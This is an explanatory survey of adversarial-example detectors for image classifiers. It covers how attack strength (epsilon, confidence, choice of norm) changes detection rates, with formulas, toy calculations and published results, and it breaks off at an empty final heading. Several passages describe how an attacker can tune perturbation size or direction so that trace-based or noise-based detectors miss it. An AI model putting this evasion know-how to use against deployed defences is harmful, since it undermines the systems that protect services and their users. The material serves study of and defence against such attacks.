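# Adversarial-example detectors and perturbation strength: why changing the size of an attack can evade detection

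## What do adversarial detectors do, and how is the strength of an attack set?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a network that labels a photograph "whale" and a barely altered copy "turtle". An adversarial detector is a test run alongside the classifier. It gives every incoming image a score and flags the image as adversarial when the score passes a threshold.

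Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013. Most later attempts to make networks classify these inputs correctly failed, so researchers turned to detecting them, which seemed easier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection schemes that had appeared within about a year. Detecting an adversarial input can be useful even when its correct label is unknown. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the examples of an autonomous drone that flies back to base when it receives a suspicious input and an online service that blocks a malicious client.

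Detection rates vary a great deal with the strength of the alteration, which the attacker chooses. "Strength" can mean at least three different quantities, and attack methods differ in which one they fix.

### Measuring a change to an image

A computer holds an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for grey images and three per pixel for colour, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Write x for the original, x′ for the altered version and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. The perturbation size is the length of δ, and there are several ways to measure a length:

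- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|, the total change.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any single number.

Take an image of four pixels and the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Its L1 size is 0.7, its L2 size is 0.5 and its L-infinity size is 0.4. Now spread the change evenly, as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The L2 size is still 0.5, but the L1 size has gone up to 1.0 and the L-infinity size has gone down to 0.25. So "larger" and "smaller" have no meaning until someone names the norm. (Some papers also use L0, a plain count of the pixels changed.)

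The gap widens with the number of pixels. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs of ten kinds of object, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, about 0.031. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) identifies this limit as the default on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack. If all 3,072 numbers move by the full 0.031, the L2 size is about 1.74 and the L1 size about 96.

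The best-known explanation of why such faint changes work is that their effects add up across many inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) consider a classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum increases by ε·m·n. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

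Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the norms matches human perception exactly, and they decline to pick a best one.

### Budget, size and confidence

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size an attack may use, and it is set in advance. Xu and colleagues call it "the strength of the adversary".

The perturbation size is what the attack actually used. It can be far below the budget, and some attacks have no budget at all.

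The confidence parameter, κ, sets a requirement on the classifier's output, not on the image. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, written Zᵢ(x) for class i, and picks the class with the highest logit. An attack with confidence κ requires the wrong class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ. The softmax, which is the usual way to convert logits to probabilities, makes each probability proportional to exp(Zᵢ), so the wrong class must be at least exp(κ) times as probable as the next most probable class. At κ = 0, the two can be equally probable. At κ = 10, the ratio is at least about 22,000 to 1, which puts the wrong class above 99.9% probability if there are ten classes. Raising κ further barely changes the probabilities, but it still changes the logits and usually the image. κ also has no natural unit, because the typical spread of logits differs between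 networks.

Researchers use "strength" for both the confidence setting, κ, and the limit on the size of the change, ε. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) raises κ for some attacks and ε for others. A larger ε usually allows more confidence, but neither setting determines the other. Goodfellow and colleagues applied one attack with the same limit (ε = 0.25 in L-infinity) to two classifiers of MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images with an average confidence of 79.3%, while the deeper one misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%.

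### How each attack sets its strength

A fixed-budget attack does as much damage as it can within ε. The oldest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It uses the loss J, the quantity that training makes small when the classifier is right, and takes one step that makes it larger:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, y for the correct label, and ∇ₓJ for the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, unless that would take it outside the valid range.

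Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the version with many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step length and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image whenever a step has gone beyond ε. The attack can begin at a random point inside the budget. Nothing in this formula stops the process once the label has changed, so PGD goes on raising the loss, and the wrong answer tends to become very confident. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around single images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the final losses fell in a narrow band. For a given image and network, then, ε pins down the damage fairly well. AutoAttack, the attack behind the RobustBench ranking, is a sequence of four attacks, two of them variants of PGD, in which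 each later attack receives the images on which the earlier ones failed.

A minimum-size attack works the other way round. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, starts from the case where the boundary between two classes is flat. If f(x) = w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other, the shortest way across is straight towards the boundary:

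r = −( f(x) / ‖w‖₂² ) · w

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the curved boundaries with flat approximations at the current point, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Because this can end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but it comes much closer than FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM the smallest ε that caused 90% of images to be misclassified, then compared the L2 norm of each attack's perturbations, divided by the L2 norm of the image. On one CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.12 for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, a network for full-size photographs, they were 0.0019 and 0.047, so FGSM's perturbations were about 25 times as large.

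The Carlini-Wagner attack also minimises size, but adds a requirement about confidence. In its L2 version, with a target class t chosen by the attacker, it looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( Zᵣ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ )

where Zₜ is the logit of the target class and Zᵣ is the highest logit among all the other classes. The second term is a penalty that falls as the target class pulls ahead, and stops falling when its lead reaches κ. From there on the attack gains nothing by more confidence and only tries to shrink δ. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. Too small, and the label never changes; too large, and the search rushes across the boundary and ends with a needlessly big perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library of attacks,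 also gives an untargeted form, in which any wrong class will do as long as it beats the right one by κ.

At κ = 0 the adversarial image is only just misclassified, so a further slight change may undo the misclassification, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. Saving the image can introduce such a change, because image formats store whole numbers from 0 to 255 and pixel values must be rounded to fit. Carlini and Wagner found that this rounding slightly degraded their smallest perturbations, which they repaired by adjusting individual pixels. With FGSM at ε = 0.1, rounding rarely affected the outcome.

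EAD, short for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, keeps the same penalty and adds an L1 term to the size. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, minimise

c · max( Zᵣ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Setting β = 0 gives the Carlini-Wagner attack. When β is positive, each step of the algorithm resets any pixel that has moved by β or less to its original value and pulls the others back by β. This favours sparse perturbations, which change fewer pixels by larger amounts.

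A toy case puts the attacks side by side. Let an image have two pixels, x = (0.8, 0.9), and let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 be the lead of the right class over the wrong one. The lead starts at 1. Working through the formulas by hand gives:

| Attack and setting | Perturbation δ | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Lead of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.5 | (−0.50, −0.50) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
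| DeepFool | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 2 | (−0.36, −0.48) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| EAD, κ = 2, large β | (0, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.00 |

In the toy case, Carlini-Wagner and EAD reach the same confidence with different perturbations, and which is smaller depends on the norm. The same pattern appears in real networks. Sharma and Chen ran both attacks without a target class on 100 CIFAR-10 images. At κ = 30, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations averaged 28.8 in L1, 0.71 in L2 and 0.073 in L-infinity, while EAD's averaged 18.9, 0.88 and 0.146. Higher confidence also requires a larger perturbation. In the toy case, each extra unit of κ adds 0.2 to the L2 size. On the real network, the average L2 size of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations rose from 0.27 at κ = 10 to 0.71 at 30, 1.42 at 50 and 2.83 at 70, so each increase of 20 in κ added more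 than the one before.

### Building a detector

One family of detectors, called trace-based, bases its score on marks that the perturbation leaves in the pixels, in the image's frequencies or in the features inside the network. SpectralDefense, the detector that Lorenz and colleagues used, applies a Fourier transform to break the image, or the network's internal response to it, into spatial frequencies. A simple statistical classifier then learns which patterns of frequency magnitudes are associated with adversarial examples.

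Stability-based detectors instead check whether the prediction stays the same after a harmless change to the input. Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, reduces the image's colour depth or smooths it, then runs the classifier on the original and the squeezed version. The score is the L1 distance between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. With several squeezers, the score is the largest of their distances.

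Detectors also differ in the data needed to build them. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, divide them into supervised and unsupervised detectors. A supervised detector learns from adversarial examples as well as clean images, so someone has to choose the attack, norm and strength used to make those examples. Granese and colleagues trained their supervised detectors on PGD examples at a single setting, ε = 0.03125 in L-infinity, and tested them on attacks in several norms, with L-infinity budgets up to 0.5, sixteen times the training value.

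Designers build an unsupervised detector using only clean images, so they do not have to choose a training attack. They still have to choose a threshold and, for feature squeezing, a colour depth and a smoothing window. Xu and colleagues used 1-bit colour for MNIST and 5-bit colour for CIFAR-10, and set the threshold so that no more than about 5% of clean images exceeded it. This limits the false-alarm rate without using any attack. Finding out how many adversarial examples score above the threshold requires testing the detector with particular attacks at particular strengths.

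### Scoring a detector

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Moving the threshold to raise the TPR also raises the FPR. In their survey of detectors, Carlini and Wagner tested two that had worked well on MNIST and found that a TPR of 70% on CIFAR-10 came with an FPR of 40%, which is too high for a practical service. The designers had made no claims for CIFAR-10.

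To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still flag many clean inputs at the threshold needed to catch most attacks. In tests by Granese and colleagues, a detector based on the statistics of natural scenes reached an AUROC of 0.885 on CIFAR-10 images that the attacker had rotated and shifted, but it had to flag 38.8% of the clean images to catch 95% of the altered ones. The threshold used to calculate this FPR at 95% TPR depends on the attack under test. A weaker or stronger attack yields a different threshold, whereas a deployed detector must use the same one for every attack.

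An attacker cares about something else, namely how many attempts both fool the classifier and escape the detector. Lorenz and colleagues calculate this undetected success rate as

undetected success rate = attack success rate × share of successful examples that the detector misses

One experiment used FGSM against a network that sorts small pictures of faces by hair colour. The attack fooled the network on 78.59% of the images, and a version of the SpectralDefense detector missed 23.67% of the adversarial examples, so about 18.6% of attempts (0.7859 × 0.2367) succeeded undetected. On CIFAR-10, the same attack fooled the classifier on 95.08% of the images, but the same kind of detector missed only 2.33% of the adversarial examples, which left an undetected success rate of 2.22%. An attack that fools the classifier more often can therefore succeed less often once a detector is added.

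Reports of the undetected success rate should also give the detector's false positive rate (FPR). A detector that flags every input reduces the undetected success rate to zero, and one that flags half of all inputs at random cuts it in half.

### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attack targets the classifier and ignores any detector. A detector-aware attack optimises a single perturbation to fool the classifier and keep the detector's score below its threshold. Carlini and Wagner call the attackers in these two cases zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. Their survey also describes a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the type of detector and how it was trained but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker trains a copy and attacks that instead, hoping that the results transfer to the original. Other papers use "static" and "adaptive" for roughly the same contrast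 between oblivious and detector-aware attacks.

Published detection rates are hard to interpret without the attack settings. Xu and colleagues reported that feature squeezing caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with false positives around 5%. Those figures are for eleven static attacks at particular settings. The Carlini-Wagner examples, for instance, had κ = 10, according to Sharma and Chen.

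An oblivious attacker can still choose any ε or κ. An attacker who raises κ step by step, submits the results and keeps those the detector accepts does learn something from the detector, but only which inputs it accepts, and doesn't need its parameters or gradients.

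## Why does detection depend on the size of the perturbation?

When an oblivious attacker raises ε, the perturbation gets larger and leaves a clearer mark in the pixels and in the features inside the network, which helps trace-based detectors. The altered image also tends to end up further past the boundary between the right class and the wrong one, where a little noise or smoothing no longer restores the right answer. Stability-based detectors rely on the wrong answer being fragile, so they start to fail once the attack has gone well past the boundary.

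The following example uses made-up round numbers so that both effects are easy to calculate, and none of its figures are experimental results. Here, r is the L2 size of the perturbation.

### Traces become clearer as the attack grows

Suppose a trace-based detector gives each image a single score. Clean images differ from each other, so their scores vary. Let these scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). A perturbation of size r raises the score by r/τ on average, where τ is the size that raises it by one standard deviation. The scores of perturbed images then follow N(r/τ, 1).

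A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%, so a threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5%. A perturbed image passes the threshold when the random part of its score exceeds 1.645 − r/τ. The true positive rate is therefore

TPR = Φ( r/τ − 1.645 )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take τ = 0.25:

- At r = 0.1 the shift is 0.4, and Φ(−1.245) is about 11%.
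- At r = 0.5 the shift is 2, and Φ(0.355) is about 64%.
- At r = 0.75 the shift is 3, and Φ(1.355) is about 91%.
- At r = 1.0 the shift is 4, and Φ(2.355) is about 99%.

At r = 0.1 the detector flags perturbed images only about twice as often as clean ones. (The AUROC at that size is Φ(0.4/√2), or about 0.61, which sounds rather less hopeless than a TPR of 11%.)

In a real detector the signal need not grow in proportion to the perturbation. Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, built a detector whose signal shrinks roughly with the square of ε. It treats each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixel values. The singular value decomposition rewrites that matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called a singular value, from the largest, s₁, down to the smallest. In natural images a few large singular values carry most of the picture, and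 the rest form a long tail near zero. A small perturbation hardly changes s₁ in relative terms, but it can multiply the values in the tail many times over. The detector therefore adds up the squares of the tail:

ρ = sₘ² + sₘ₊₁² + … + s_P²

Here P is the number of singular values, and m is the first position at which the singular value is at most 1% of s₁ in 95% of the clean training images. The detector accepts an image if its ρ lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles for clean training images and flags it otherwise, so the false positive rate is about 10%.

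If the perturbation changes sᵢ by eᵢ, which is proportional to ε, then sᵢ² becomes sᵢ² + 2sᵢeᵢ + eᵢ². Where sᵢ is nearly zero, only eᵢ² is left, and it is proportional to ε². Kumar gives the change in ρ as of order ε², although the middle term, which is proportional to ε, can matter where the tail is not so close to zero. If the change scales with ε², an attack with an ε 100 times smaller produces a signal 10,000 times smaller.

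The accepted range for MNIST ended at ρ = 0.0027. If FGSM moves all 784 pixels by 0.01, the squares of the changes add up to 0.078, about 29 times that limit, so only a small part of the perturbation has to fall in the tail for the detector to catch it. At ε = 0.0001, the sum is 0.0000078, about 0.3% of the limit. This matches the experiments, in which the detector caught every MNIST adversarial example from three attacks, including FGSM and PGD, at each tested ε from 0.01 to 0.3, but could not identify FGSM examples at ε = 0.0001.

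The detector's failure at ε = 0.0001 may not matter much in practice. That perturbation is about a fortieth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the image in an ordinary format would erase it, and Kumar doesn't report how often such small changes fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 90% of examples at ε = 0.01 but only 78% to 81% at ε = 0.3. Whatever the reason, a larger perturbation does not guarantee a higher detection rate, even for a detector that looks for traces of the attack.

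Larger perturbations are usually easier to detect. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) found that larger values of ε generally fooled their classifier more often but made the examples easier to detect. Human observers in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also did poorly on small perturbations, but recognised most altered images at ε = 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255, the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that attacks with a low ε are more dangerous, though this holds only if such a small change is enough to fool the classifier.

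### Instability peaks at the boundary and then fades

For the stability-based detector, suppose the classifier is linear, so the boundary between the two classes is flat. A clean image is at distance m = 0.5 from this boundary. The detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 to each pixel value and checks whether the label changes.

Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can change the label. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. For an image at distance d from the boundary, on either side, the label changes with probability

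P(flip) = Φ( −d/σ )

The probability that noise changes the clean image's label is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. An attack that moves the image straight toward the boundary reaches it at r = m, so after a perturbation of size r the distance to the boundary is |r − m|. At r = 0.5 the image lies on the boundary and noise changes its label half the time, though the attack has to go slightly further to succeed. At r = 0.75 the distance is 0.25 and the probability is Φ(−1), about 16%. At r = 1.0 the distance is 0.5 again, so the probability falls back to 2.3%.

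So this test cannot distinguish an attack of twice the minimum size from a clean image, and a larger attack appears more stable than a clean one.

If the detector makes ten noisy copies of an image and flags the image when at least two of them change label, the binomial formula gives the detection rates in the last column below.

| Size r | Does it fool the classifier? | Trace detector flags | One noisy copy changes label | Noise detector flags |
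|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | – | 5% | 2.3% | 2% |
| 0.1 | No | 11% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | Only just | 64% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 91% | 16% | 49% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 99% | 2.3% | 2% |

An attacker facing the trace detector should use the smallest perturbation that works. Against the noise detector, the same attacker should double it.

The formula for the noise test rearranges one that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If noise with standard deviation σ makes a linear classifier err with probability μ, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is about 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the noise itself typically has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. It still rarely changes the label because almost all of its length runs parallel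 to the boundary, whereas an attacker aims the whole perturbation straight at the boundary.

Image classifiers are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for them. They took test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate around each one, and used PGD to find the nearest error they could. Most of the results were close to the linear prediction. This supports treating the boundary as flat on the clean side, but it doesn't show what happens on the other side, where the adversarial examples are.

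Some tests, such as feature squeezing, smooth or compress the image instead of adding noise, and these too undo small perturbations more easily than large ones. Kumar offers a possible explanation, based on compression that keeps only the image's largest singular values and their patterns. If the perturbation is much smaller than those values and the gaps between them, it barely changes the values or patterns, so the compressed adversarial image is nearly the same as the compressed original and the classifier returns the correct label. A large perturbation doesn't meet this condition and can survive the compression.

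### The two signals in real networks

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It builds one score of each kind for the same classifier, using only clean images.

Their first score, Recovery Testing, is a trace score. It uses small auxiliary networks to reconstruct the features in earlier layers from those in the last layer. The reconstruction works well for clean images. The score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. Their other score, Logit-layer Testing, measures instability. It slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the predicted probabilities with the change in the internal features. The score is high when the output changes a lot while the features change little.

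On CIFAR-10, as the perturbation budget rose from 0.01 to 0.1, Recovery Testing generally got better at detecting the attacks, while Logit-layer Testing often got worse.

Part of the decline probably comes from how Logit-layer Testing treats confidence. Its formula multiplies the change in the output by the entropy of the original prediction, a measure of how undecided the classifier is. The entropy is 0.69 when two classes are tied at 50%, and about 0.008 when one is at 99.9%. A large perturbation that produces a very confident wrong answer therefore lowers the score for any given change in the output.

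Yun and colleagues also measured how a perturbation grows through the network. For 12 combinations of dataset and model, they compared each clean image with an altered copy and recorded how much each layer amplified the difference. At least one layer amplified it beyond a limit set from harmless transformations in 87.5% of pairs when the alteration was an attack, compared with 3.6% when it was harmless. On average, a single step between layers accounted for 70% of the amplification in attacked pairs. An attack can therefore change a network's features much more than the change in the pixels suggests.

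In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested a detector on ImageNet at two perturbation budgets. The detector combines how much the predicted probabilities change when Gaussian noise is added with how many steps an attack needs to change the label. The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector, and the false positive rate was 5%. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the detector caught 97.6% of the PGD examples and 98.1% of those made with the Carlini-Wagner loss. At a budget of 0.1, it caught 89.6% and 57.0%.

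The larger attacks escaped detection more often, though the increase varied widely. The detector flags an image when either of its parts raises an alarm, so these figures don't isolate the noise test. The toy example also leaves out changes in probability, because it counts only changes of label. Yu and colleagues point out that an attack that drives the wrong class close to 100% probability can increase the change that noise produces, because the probability has further to fall. Extreme confidence can therefore make an attack easier for a noise test to catch, provided that the noise still disturbs the prediction. This may partly explain why PGD stayed easier to catch at the larger budget.

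More recent detectors show signs of the same weakness. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) studied object detection networks, which find and name the things in a picture. Their networks represent each class as a string of bits, and the detector scores how badly the predicted bits fit together. For several attacks, the AUROC rose with ε until it reached 100%. For an attack that makes objects vanish from the output, the AUROC fell slightly once ε exceeded 4, as the network became more confident in the wrong answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports almost 100% detection of the smallest L2 perturbations that fool the classifier, but acknowledges misses when the attacker can make large perturbations.

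### What the flat boundary leaves out

The "twice the minimum size" result depends on three simplifying assumptions: the boundary is flat, there is only one clean image, and the attack takes the shortest route.

Real decision boundaries are curved and seem to wrap around adversarial examples. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) describes adversarial images as lying in a cone surrounded by the natural class, so random noise tends to push them back towards the correct label. According to *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), tests that add noise assume that the noise will partly undo a perturbation that is not robust.

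Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured this asymmetry using an image's persistence, the largest noise level up to which at least 70% of its noisy copies keep its label. If the boundary were flat, an image at distance d from it would have persistence d/0.524 on either side. The researchers followed a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that the network VGG16 labelled as another bird. Persistence dropped sharply where the label changed, which they take as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class. Across many goldfinch images and attack targets, persistence averaged 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. Most of the attacks in that comparison had a fixed budget and didn't stop at the boundary, so in a deep network the wrong label can stay fragile further past the boundary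 than the toy example suggests.

Very simple networks gave the opposite result, with adversarial images more stable than natural ones, as in the toy example beyond r = 1.0. On MNIST, a network with a single layer had an average persistence of 0.93 for natural images and 1.68 for adversarial ones. With the strongest regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small), the figures were 1.92 and 12.22. Bell and colleagues attribute the greater stability of the adversarial images to the large distortion that the attack needed. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the average distortion was nearly the same for the first of these networks (0.123) and a small convolutional network (0.12), yet in the convolutional network persistence fell from 0.35 for natural images to 0.027 for adversarial ones.

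Clean images also lie at varied distances from the boundary. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) analyses two classes that form Gaussian clouds with a flat boundary between them. If the centre of each cloud is three standard deviations from the boundary, the best classifier mislabels about 0.1% of images. By the normal formula, an L2 budget of two standard deviations can fool it on about 16% of images, a budget of three on about 50%, and a budget of four on about 84%. An attack with a single ε therefore moves some images far into the wrong class, moves others just across the boundary, and fails on the rest. Noise changes the labels of clean images near the boundary about as easily as those of minimum-size adversarial examples, so the detector must either flag these clean images by mistake or use a more lenient threshold.

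Finally, the attacker can choose a direction as well as a size. A perturbation of size r at an angle θ to the shortest route moves the image only r·cos θ towards a flat boundary. At 60 degrees, a perturbation of size 1.0 ends on the boundary of the toy classifier, where the noise test works best, instead of 0.5 beyond it. The trace can also depend on direction, so τ can differ from one direction to another. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) shows in theory that typical images can be stable under random perturbations and still have adversarial examples nearby, in directions that random sampling is very unlikely to find.

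### The classifier's margin sets the smallest useful attack

The margin m of a clean image is its distance to the boundary, which for a linear classifier is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, as in the DeepFool formula. A perturbation with an L2 size smaller than m can't change the label, so missing one does little harm. In the toy example, the perturbation of size 0.1 escapes the trace detector 89% of the time, but it doesn't fool the classifier.

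The detection rate for minimum-size attacks can depend as much on the classifier as on the detector. If the classifier's margin is 0.1, the smallest working attack has size 0.1, and the trace detector catches only 11% of such attacks. If the margin is 1.0, the smallest working attack has size 1.0, and the same detector catches 99%.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images increased the average margin, or distance to the nearest error, and that training on adversarial examples increased it more. Attackers should then need larger perturbations, which leave clearer traces.

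The margin also limits how much noise a stability test can use. With a margin of 0.1 and the same σ of 0.25, noise would change the label of a clean image 34% of the time, making the test useless unless the noise were reduced. Yu and colleagues found a similar difference between their ImageNet classifier, which tolerated noise with σ = 0.1, and their CIFAR-10 classifier, which tolerated only σ = 0.01. They advise against using their detector where clean images are this sensitive to noise.

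For the trace detector in the example, a TPR of 95% requires r/τ to reach 3.29, or r = 0.82. With a margin of 0.5, an attacker can choose any r between 0.5 and 0.82, fool the classifier every time and escape detection in more than 5% of attempts. A margin of 0.82 or more would eliminate this range.

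## Why do detectors trained on large perturbations miss small ones?

A supervised detector trained only on large perturbations can learn to detect only the strong traces they leave. A small perturbation may also leave a trace too weak to detect, in which case training on small perturbations won't help much. Experiments since 2017 have found both causes, though in different detectors.

### Training at one size and testing at another

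Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small neural network that branches off the classifier partway through. It takes the classifier's internal features at that point as input and outputs the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the image is adversarial. They first trained the classifier as usual and froze it. Then they used a single attack to make an adversarial copy of every training image, and trained the branch to distinguish the originals from the copies.

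On CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer network that labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly, and the detector was trained on 45,000 images and their adversarial copies. The attacks were FGSM and both L-infinity and L2 versions of DeepFool and the basic iterative method (BIM, essentially PGD without the random start). The L-infinity budgets were small, from 1/255 to 4/255. Metzen and colleagues scored each detector by its accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing gives 50%.

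Detectors did well when tested on the same attack they were trained on. Detection accuracy was above 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that reduced it below 10%. When the maximum perturbation ε differed between training and testing, detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at a larger one, but those trained at a large ε did poorly at a smaller one.

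The trace model from the previous section, in which a perturbation of size r raises the average score by r/0.25, gives a simple explanation of this asymmetry. Suppose training sets the threshold halfway between the average scores of clean and adversarial images, which is the best place when the two are equally common.

- Training at r = 1.0 puts the threshold at 2. The detector flags 98% of attacks of size 1.0 and only 2% of clean images, but it catches just 50% of attacks of size 0.5.
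- Training at r = 0.5 puts the threshold at 1. The detector catches 84% of attacks of size 0.5 and 99.9% of those of size 1.0, but it also flags 16% of clean images.

So a detector trained on small perturbations catches both sizes but raises more false alarms. In this model, the detectors trained on small and large perturbations rank all images in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. A real network may also learn different features from large perturbations than from small ones, and changing the threshold would not fix that. We can't use the accuracy figures to tell the two explanations apart, because those figures combine missed attacks and false alarms.

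Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, with 10,000 training images, 500 test images and a standard classifier called VGG16. The asymmetry was roughly the same, except that the detector trained and tested on the L2 version of BIM at ε = 400 did no better than chance. Detectors reached at least 85% accuracy on every other attack, including L2 BIM at budgets of 800 and 1,200. These budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale. If the input has VGG16's usual 224 × 224 pixels, a budget of 400 amounts to changing every colour value by about one step out of 255, and 1,200 to about three.

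A detector's failure on small perturbations, even after training on them, doesn't prove that they are undetectable. The detector trained at ε = 400 didn't learn to detect perturbations of that size, but the one trained at ε = 1,200 classified the ε = 400 images with 78% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser can get stuck when the patterns are very subtle, and that another detector design or other training settings might have succeeded.

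### Training on one attack and testing on another

Detection depends on the type of attack as well as its size. The following table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet detectors against each of the five attacks. BIM had a budget of 2/255 in L-infinity and 800 in L2.

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM, L-infinity | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
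| FGSM | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| BIM, L-infinity | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| BIM, L2 | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

A detector trained on FGSM had 61% accuracy against the L2 version of DeepFool, not far above guessing. The detectors trained on DeepFool had at least 81% accuracy against every attack. Metzen and colleagues call an attack strong when it fools the classifier and is hard to detect. By that definition, DeepFool is the strongest of the five attacks and FGSM the weakest. They conclude that detectors generalize best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

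Training a detector on minimum-size attacks does not always make it work on other attacks. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did not carry over well to the other attacks, while detectors trained on BIM did relatively well on DeepFool. The reason isn't clear. One possible factor is that the CIFAR-10 detectors for DeepFool branched off at a later layer than the others, so they learned from different features. On ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues capped DeepFool's perturbations at 6/255 in L-infinity to prevent visible changes.

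### A detector retrained for every attack

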